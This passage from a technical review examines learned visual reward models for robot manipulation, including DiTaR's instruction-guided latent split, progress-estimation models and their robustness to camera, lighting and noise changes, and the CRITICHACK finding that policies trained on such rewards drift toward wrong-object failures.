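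XIPER also applied its reward to recordings of a real robot arm, using expert videos from a simulator. The translator removed cables and other hardware from the images, and the resulting rewards followed the true ones fairly closely. XIPER did not train a policy on the real arm.

### Letting the instruction supply the task

In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind RILIR) try to remove irrelevant detail before predicting anything. Their method, DiTaR, learns from videos paired with a written instruction, such as "press the button", and needs no recorded actions. It uses the instruction to split what happens in a video into the part relevant to the task and the rest.

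DiTaR first passes a five-frame clip through an existing video compressor, which produces one set of numbers, $V_0$, for the start of the clip and another, $V_1$, for the rest. The division then takes two stages.

In the first, an encoder looks at the clip and the instruction and produces a small code $z^{\text{irr}}$. A decoder has to reconstruct the later part of the clip from the start, the code and the instruction $\ell$:

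$$\hat V_1 = V_0 + D(V_0, z^{\text{irr}}, \ell).$$

A penalty limits how much information the code can hold. Since the decoder already has the instruction, the code should mostly contain the other details needed for the reconstruction.

In the second stage, the first encoder and the decoder stay fixed. A new encoder looks at the clip and produces a second code, $z^{\text{rel}}$, which takes the place of the instruction:

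$$\hat V_1 = V_0 + D(V_0, z^{\text{irr}}, z^{\text{rel}}).$$

DiTaR trains only this encoder. For the decoder to reconstruct the clip, the encoder has to extract from the video the information that the instruction previously provided. DiTaR uses the encoder's output code as the task-relevant description of the clip.

Suppose the video shows a gripper closing a drawer under a flickering light. "Close the drawer" helps predict which way the drawer will move but doesn't help predict the flicker, so the flicker should go into the first code. In the second stage, the decoder still receives the flicker from the first code, and the new encoder has to supply the fact that the drawer is closing.

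The division isn't guaranteed to be this clean. The instruction given to the decoder doesn't specify how fast the gripper moves or where it will be in a fraction of a second, so the first code has to contain some of the movement that matters for the task. The second encoder trains on the same reconstruction error as the first, which encourages it to encode any detail that the fixed decoder can use. For the method to work, $z^{\text{rel}}$ must contain more than the instruction. If it encoded only "close the drawer", it would be the same throughout the video, and a model given the instruction could predict it perfectly however badly the robot behaved.

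The codes may omit a still background for a simpler reason. The decoder receives $V_0$ and only has to predict what changes, so neither code needs to describe it. A moving background does change, and the first code would have to describe that change.

### From prediction error to reward

DiTaR next trains a *rectified-flow* model, a relative of the diffusion model, to predict the task code from the preceding five frames and the instruction. It mixes the true code with random noise $\epsilon$,

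$$z_\tau = (1 - \tau)\, z^{\text{rel}} + \tau \epsilon,$$

where $\tau$ is between 0 and 1, and the model $f$ has to recover the original code. The mean squared error is the *residual*

$$e_t = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\left[\frac{1}{d}\,\big\| f(z_\tau, \text{history}, \ell, \tau) - z^{\text{rel}}_t \big\|^2\right],$$

where $d$ is the length of the code. In practice, DiTaR averages over two random mixtures. A small residual means that the latest movement is close to what the model expects for this task after these frames.

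DiTaR turns the residual into a compatibility score between 0 and 1, $\phi_t = e^{-e_t}$, and rewards its change over four steps:

$$r_t = \phi_t - \phi_{t-4}.$$

If the residual falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the score rises from 0.61 to 0.82, and the reward is the increase, 0.21. A lighting change that lowered every score by the same amount would not affect the reward. But if the change added 1 to every residual, it would multiply every score by $e^{-1}$ and shrink the reward from 0.21 to 0.08.

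Taking differences also limits what the reward can teach. Over an episode of $T$ steps, nearly all the terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=5}^{T} (\phi_t - \phi_{t-4}) = \sum_{t=T-3}^{T} \phi_t \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{4} \phi_t .$$

Without discounting, the total depends only on the first four scores and the last four. With DiTaR's discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the return also includes about 4% of what the agent would receive if the reward were the score itself. The agent therefore gains very little by lingering in movements that the model predicts easily, whereas lingering was a problem with VIPER. But the reward also does little to distinguish the best complete behaviour from others, and mostly gives the agent earlier feedback.

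DiTaR adds a sparse task reward and an exploration bonus to the learned reward, and relies on the task reward to define success. Li and colleagues acknowledge this dependence as a limitation. Someone has to provide a way to detect success, and the agents have an easier problem than the walker, which never receives the true reward.

### Policies trained in the original scenes

The policy experiments used 12 Meta-World tasks and four from ManiSkill. Every agent received the sparse reward and an exploration bonus, and the methods differed in the learned reward they added. ReWiND, one of the competitors, estimates how far the task has progressed. These are average success rates at the end of training:

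| Learned reward | Meta-World | ManiSkill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% |

DiTaR's advantage on Meta-World is large, and it finished with a success rate of at least 80% on 11 of the 12 tasks. The competing rewards often did worse than no learned reward. Diffusion Reward's 13.1% is hard to reconcile with its strong Meta-World results in Huang and colleagues' own tests. The two sets of tasks overlap only partly, which may explain some of the difference, but DiTaR's lead over Diffusion Reward could also reflect how well Diffusion Reward was reproduced.

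The methods also learned from different videos. VIPER, Diffusion Reward and ReWiND trained on expert videos of the simulated tasks. DiTaR trained on a large mixture of videos, 95% from real robots with various bodies and camera positions and 5% from the two simulators. This variety may explain some of DiTaR's advantage.

An ablation provides better evidence for the two-stage split. When Li and colleagues replaced the task code with one from an ordinary reconstruction encoder that had no access to the instruction, success on Meta-World fell from 94.3% to 67.2%. The flow model and the form of the reward stayed the same. So the task code contributes a lot, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from that of two-stage training. Using the score itself as the reward, instead of its change, also slowed learning on several tasks.

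These policies all learned in the simulators' original scenes, with no visual mismatch. The ablation therefore shows that the task code gives a better reward in those scenes, but not that it makes the reward robust to a mismatch.

### How much the rewards move

To test robustness, Li and colleagues altered recorded expert videos and measured how much each reward changed. The robot's behaviour was the same as before, so a good reward should have stayed the same too. They also shuffled chunks of the videos, which should lower the reward because the task no longer happens in the right order. The table gives the size of the change for the visual alterations, and the direction as well for shuffling:

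| Videos and alteration | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, camera moved | 24.3% | 42.8% | 44.6% | 59.5% |
| Meta-World, camera turned 8° | 28.3% | 44.7% | 40.9% | 55.0% |
| Meta-World, heavy lighting change | 19.4% | 39.3% | 49.7% | 30.1% |
| Meta-World, shuffled | −28.9% | +0.5% | −9.3% | −15.9% |
| Real robot, camera moved | 4.2% | 32.3% | 10.2% | 60.8% |
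| Real robot, camera turned 8° | 4.3% | 34.7% | 16.1% | 30.0% |
| Real robot, heavy lighting change | 1.6% | 21.0% | 29.5% | 10.2% |
| Real robot, shuffled | −7.0% | −1.6% | −11.8% | +19.1% |

DiTaR's reward changed by the smallest percentage under every visual alteration, but percentages are a poor way to compare different rewards because they depend on where each reward has its zero. A fall from 10 to 8 is 20%. If the designer adds 90 to every reward, the same fall is from 100 to 98, or 2%, although an agent in episodes of fixed length would learn the same thing. It is also unclear whether DiTaR's figures describe the compatibility score or its change over four steps. The four-step change averages close to zero over an episode, so percentages of it would be erratic.

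Comparing rows within one column avoids the problem of the zero, because both percentages have the same denominator. In Meta-World, the lighting change moved DiTaR's reward two thirds as much as shuffling the video did. For VIPER, the lighting change had over five times the effect of shuffling, and for ReWiND about twice the effect. DiTaR therefore separates behaviour from appearance much better than the others, but a modest 8° turn of the camera in Meta-World still moved its reward by 28.3%, almost as much as shuffling, which seriously disrupts the task. On the real robot's videos, shuffling had more than four times the effect of the lighting change.

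DiTaR also did well on a test related to VIPER's tendency to reward standing still. Duplicating frames in real-robot videos, so that less happened, lowered DiTaR's reward by 26.4% but raised VIPER's by 5.3%.

### A steady reward and a successful policy

A reward that changes little on altered expert videos won't necessarily train a good policy in an altered environment. A constant reward wouldn't change at all, and a policy would learn nothing from it. The shuffled videos show that DiTaR's reward isn't constant, but a beginner's mistakes look different from an expert's video in the wrong order. For a policy to learn, the reward must still be higher for better behaviour than for worse behaviour when both take place in the altered scene. The policy also has to choose actions from the altered images, which a test of the reward alone doesn't cover.

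DiTaR's camera and lighting tests and XIPER's test on the real arm support only the claim about the reward. XIPER's colour and body experiments and FORM's experiments with irrelevant bits test policy learning in an altered environment without the task reward, but none of them puts a changing background behind the agent. Wang and colleagues used varied backgrounds but kept the full task reward.

DiTaR's real-robot experiments don't fill this gap. Li and colleagues used each learned reward to label the same 150 demonstrations of three tabletop tasks, then trained a policy on each labelled set without further practice. DiTaR's policy succeeded in 83.3% of 30 trials, compared with 43.3% for ReWiND, 26.7% for Diffusion Reward and 16.7% for VIPER. This is a large difference for a physical robot, but Li and colleagues didn't deliberately change the scene in these trials. They also didn't test a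 cloned policy, so the results don't show how much any of the rewards improved on copying the demonstrations.

A moving background would be a particularly informative test for DiTaR, because it could affect the reward despite the two-stage split. The flow model predicts the filtered task code from the preceding unfiltered frames, which supply 24,576 numbers, compared with 128 in the task code. If a video behind the robot made those frames unfamiliar, the prediction could get worse even if the task code were free of distractors, and the agent would lose reward because of scenery it can't control.

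## Reward models that estimate task progress under visual change

DiTaR rewards a robot for moving the way its model predicts an expert would. A *progress model* instead estimates how much of the task is complete, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A half-open drawer should score about 0.5 in any kitchen, so the agent's frames don't have to match an expert's frames from the same kitchen.

### Labels from the order of the frames

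*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that most progress models take camera images and a written instruction. Others take a goal image or a demonstration instead of the instruction. The training labels often come from time alone, so frame $t$ of a successful recording with $T$ frames gets the label $t/T$.

Progress labels, which rise from near 0 in the first frame to 1 in the last, offer some protection against distracting backgrounds. A still background looks the same in every frame, so it doesn't help a model predict the label, whereas a discriminator can use it to identify the expert. But an unfamiliar background can still disturb a progress estimate, and if a shadow moved across the table during every recording, the model could learn to estimate progress from the shadow.

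Time labels suit tasks that have an end. If the expert walker stands up in the first tenth of its recording and then stays up, the remaining frames look alike but have labels from 0.1 to 1, so the best single prediction for a standing walker is about 0.55.

A model trained only on successes may also learn that any movement is progress. ReWiND counters this by playing part of a recording backwards. For example, if a drawer opens over three frames labeled 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the rewound version then repeats the second and first frames, labeled 0.5 and 0.25. ReWiND also pairs videos with the wrong instruction and labels them 0. Neither technique teaches the model to ignore scenery, and ReWiND's reward changed by 10% to 61% in DiTaR's camera and lighting tests.

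*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applied similar training to over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Its model, Robometer, builds on a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text. It takes eight frames and an instruction, and estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame. During training it also predicts which of two videos shows the task done better. Training can therefore include failed attempts, even though nobody can say how much progress they contain, because the model only has to rank them below a success. RoboReward, another model of this kind, gives a score from 1 to 5.

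### Noise on every frame

*PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how image noise affects progress estimates. Its benchmark contains 1,800 pairs of moments from recordings of 816 tasks. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the second moment is further along in the task than the first. This is true of half the pairs, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the noisy image is

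$$\tilde I = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Ji and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.10$. The stronger setting gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, like the mild white noise in the earlier pixel example, and also dims the picture by 10%.

They compared progress models with CLIP, a network that measures how well two images, or an image and a text, match. The most accurate progress model, Robo-Dopamine, predicts how much of the *remaining* task lies between two moments. If progress rises from $p$ to $q$, its target is

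$$\frac{q-p}{1-p} .$$

When progress rises, the target is the gain as a share of the progress remaining, so going from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.5, while going from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as only 0.11. This makes small adjustments near the end of the task easier to detect. When progress falls, the target is the loss as a share of the progress already made.

Each cell gives the accuracy without noise, at 0.05 and at 0.10. The average gives the four settings equal weight.

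| Scorer | Real robots | Simulation | Handheld grippers | Human hands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.74, 0.73, 0.70 | 0.89, 0.88, 0.84 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.78 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.68 | 0.83, 0.81, 0.75 |
| VLAC | 0.68, 0.71, 0.63 | 0.71, 0.70, 0.64 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.70, 0.63, 0.65 | 0.71, 0.69, 0.66 |
| RoboReward | 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 | 0.22, 0.23, 0.17 | 0.19, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.23, 0.25, 0.17 | 0.20, 0.23, 0.16 |
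| CLIP, images (small) | 0.57, 0.57, 0.53 | 0.62, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.58, 0.62, 0.59 | 0.53, 0.59, 0.53 | 0.57, 0.60, 0.57 |
| CLIP, images (large) | 0.59, 0.56, 0.56 | 0.64, 0.62, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.64, 0.63 | 0.56, 0.51, 0.54 | 0.59, 0.58, 0.58 |
| CLIP, text (small) | 0.46, 0.47, 0.47 | 0.46, 0.46, 0.47 | 0.51, 0.53, 0.53 | 0.46, 0.49, 0.54 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.50 |
| CLIP, text (large) | 0.48, 0.48, 0.49 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.47 | 0.42, 0.43, 0.49 | 0.52, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.46, 0.46, 0.49 |

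In Ji and colleagues' table, Robo-Dopamine and VLAC remain more accurate than CLIP at both noise levels, but their accuracy also falls more. Robo-Dopamine's average falls by 8 points, and by 13 on videos of human hands, while the CLIP averages hardly change because they are already close to chance. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that progress models generally tolerate noise better than CLIP.

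RoboReward is an exception among the progress models because its accuracy is 0.20, far below chance, even without noise. Ji and colleagues attribute this to its coarse scoring scale, which often gives two similar moments the same score. That would explain the low accuracy if ties count as errors.

Some of the small changes are probably due to chance. The handheld and human settings have only 200 pairs each, so an accuracy of 0.7 has a standard error of about 3 points. The clean results also differ from those elsewhere in the paper, where Robo-Dopamine's accuracies are 9 or 10 points higher in every setting. This unexplained difference is larger than the average effect of the noise. Some of the paper's researchers also built Robo-Dopamine, and the benchmark measures step size the same way the model does.

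The experiment also added the noise to every frame that a scorer used, including any reference images, so it did not compare a clean demonstration with a noisy attempt, which an imitating agent's reward would have to do. White noise is among the easier disturbances for the methods in earlier sections, so these results are little evidence of how the scorers would perform with a video background.

### Finding the agent's place in a demonstration

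*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original problem by altering the rollout and leaving the demonstration clean. Its model scores how well two five-frame clips match. It is trained on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, where clips from the same part of a video count as a match, and clips from other parts, other videos or the same part in reverse do not. Random cropping and colour changes during training are meant to make the model less sensitive to differences in appearance.

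To compute a reward, RARM cuts one successful demonstration into clips $r_1, \dots, r_M$ and gives each a progress value according to its position. It then finds the clip that best matches the agent's latest clip $c_t$:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j\, g(c_t, r_j) .$$

The agent earns 1 if this clip has a higher progress value than any it has reached before *and* the match is good enough, and 0 otherwise. "Good enough" means

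$$g(c_t, r_{j^*}) \ge m_{j^*} - 0.5 ,$$

where $m_j$ is the best score that clip $r_j$ gets against the demonstration's own clips.

If a lighting change lowers every score by the same amount, the best match stays the same, much as in optimal transport. But RARM sets its threshold by comparing the demonstration with itself under the original lighting, so if the scores fall too far, it rejects every match and the agent receives no reward. A false match can also block later rewards. If glare makes an early clip match the demonstration at progress 0.9, the agent immediately receives a reward of 1, then nothing for its real progress until it passes 0.9.

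Yang and colleagues tested RARM on a recording of a two-armed robot folding a shirt. They altered it with white glare, a green tint, a black box over part of the picture or a perspective warp, and compared each version with a different, unaltered demonstration. In all four cases, the estimated progress stayed close to a straight line from start to finish.

This is encouraging, but the study starts from a single successful rollout and gives only curves, without error figures. It doesn't show whether a failed attempt would still receive a low reward after the same alterations. In a clean comparison, a failed fold received half the reward of a successful one. Without the threshold on match quality, the failed fold received 1.89 times the reward of the successful one. RARM therefore depends heavily on this threshold, which visual changes could disrupt.

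One experiment trained policies on a simulated pulling task from Meta-World, using a demonstration in which the object had a different colour, shape and texture from the one the agent had to pull. The agents learned about as well as with an ordinary demonstration, although they also received a reward for actually completing the task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that large changes of viewpoint or scene may still make RARM less reliable.

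### Altered images that keep their progress label

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, trained a progress model on the kinds of change it might meet. They used an image-editing model to alter frames from successful recordings. Some edits partly covered the scene, changed the background, added or removed irrelevant objects, or recoloured objects other than the target. These edits don't affect the task, so frame $i$ of a recording with $T$ frames keeps its label,

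$$\Phi(\text{edited frame } i) = \Phi(\text{original frame } i) = \frac{i}{T-1} .$$

The model must also predict no progress between each edited frame and its original, so training penalizes it for responding to the new background.

Other edits turned successes into failures, for instance by emptying the gripper or putting the wrong object in it, and those frames got the negative of the original label. An engineer still has to choose the edits, as with C-LAIfO's image alterations, but an image editor can change the background without changing the robot.

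To test the model, Xu and colleagues added up its predicted changes along each recording and measured how well the totals followed the true order of the frames, with 1 meaning perfect order. On edited frames that should keep their label, the new model scored 0.906 when given only the frames to compare and images of the start and goal. The earlier Robo-Dopamine model scored higher, at 0.939, with the same kind of input. The new model scored 0.958 when also given earlier and intermediate frames as context.

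The extra frames in this test came from the original recording, so they showed the unedited robot shortly before and between the edited moments. An agent practising in an altered scene has no such frames. The gain from 0.906 to 0.958 therefore shows that unedited context frames help, but doesn't establish that the edits made the model robust.

The policy experiments are better evidence that the edited images are useful. Without history, adding the edited images to the reward model's training raised average success on three simulated tasks from 72.2% to 80.6%. With frames from the agent's own history, it raised success from 75.1% to 86.8%. On a real robot that had to fit a block onto pegs, successful insertions rose from 46 to 50 out of 80 without history and from 67 to 71 out of 80 with it, but these gains could easily be chance.

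All these agents also received the true task reward. In simulation, agents trained on that reward alone reached 85.8%, though with over three times as much training. Xu and colleagues introduced the label-keeping edits and the failure edits at the same time, so the gains may come mostly from better recognition of failures. They trained each version once and do not report deliberately changing how the scenes looked where the policies practised.

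### Success and failure rising together

A progress model can score recorded videos accurately and still teach a robot to do the wrong thing. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed this by training policies on rewards from Robometer and RoboReward. It determined what the robot had done from the simulator's physical state, which the reward models did not have access to.

In the main task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the arm failed the task and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. Each training run started from the same policy, trained on demonstrations, and used 5,040 practice episodes. Luo and colleagues tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions.

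For comparison, they trained other policies in exactly the same way on the simulator's true measure of task completion. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the average change in percentage points, over five runs for Robometer's success estimate and for true completion, and three for the others:

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
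|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, progress estimate with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer's success estimate led to 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the true reward (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 13.0). Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the increase.

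The policies behaved similarly on a physical arm, with 120 trials per reward. After training on Robometer, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials and succeeded in 17.5%. After training on true completion, it opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% and succeeded in 20.0%. Training on Robometer raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, so an engineer who tracked only that rate might have concluded that training was going well.

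In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. Robometer tended to give higher scores for stacking whichever cube lay in one particular position. When a nearly identical decoy lay there, training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on the true reward eliminated them. In two other arrangements, training on Robometer also eliminated them, and success reached 88% and 84%. Luo and colleagues had predicted all three outcomes before training.

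### Why accurate scores on recordings aren't enough

Robometer looks accurate on the starting policy's attempts at the drawer task. A randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures are attempts that achieve little, which are easy to recognise. Successes outscore those 91.4% of the time and outscore the 72 wrong-object failures only 53.9% of the time. The overall figure is a weighted average:

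$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850 .$$

Training changes those weights. Suppose it maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty. The best new policy then multiplies the probability of each attempt $\tau$ by a factor that depends on its score $r(\tau)$:

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta} .$$

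With a strong penalty, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Here the overall average is 0.32, while successes average 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, so both become more common and attempts that achieve little become less common. The wrong drawer doesn't have to score higher than the right one for this to happen.

The starting figures allow a rough prediction. If every attempt had its group's average score, the remaining failures would score about 0.18. With $\beta = 0.5$, success would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. After training, the measured rates were 27% for success and 25% for wrong-object failures. The formula is only approximate for this kind of training because a policy can also learn behaviour it never showed before.

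A reward model can also do poorly on recordings and still help training. RoboReward did worse than guessing in Ji and colleagues' test, but training with its rewards still raised success at the drawer task. Luo and colleagues averaged over its possible scores, which gives a finer scale than whole numbers and may explain part of the difference. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a robot trained with Robometer's reward passed an object between two arms in only 5 of 30 attempts, compared with 14 when it learned from success alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat accurate progress estimates, robustness to visual change and usefulness for training as separate properties that need separate tests.

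Tests on altered recordings, such as DiTaR's and RARM's, have the same problem because they don't show which failures would score well in the altered scene, and training will make those failures more common. Luo and colleagues didn't alter the lighting or background, so their results don't show whether visual changes make the problem worse.

They suggest checking a reward before training by running the starting policy, labelling the outcomes and comparing average scores. In the drawer task, the warning sign is that attempts on the wrong object score higher on average than all attempts combined. In stacking, where the policy mainly chooses between two cubes, the warning sign is that wrong-object attempts score higher on average than correct stacks. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. It needs only a few hundred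 attempts, so an engineer could repeat it in the altered scene, but someone has to know which kinds of failure to look for.

Luo and colleagues also corrected the reward in simulation. After each attempt, they moved every object that the instruction didn't mention back to its original place, rendered the images again and scored those. Training on these scores raised success at the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true reward. A simulator could remove a visual mismatch from the reward in a similar way, by rendering the agent's movements against the expert's plain backdrop before scoring them. The policy would still have to act on the altered images, and a robot practising in a real room has no simulator that records where everything is.
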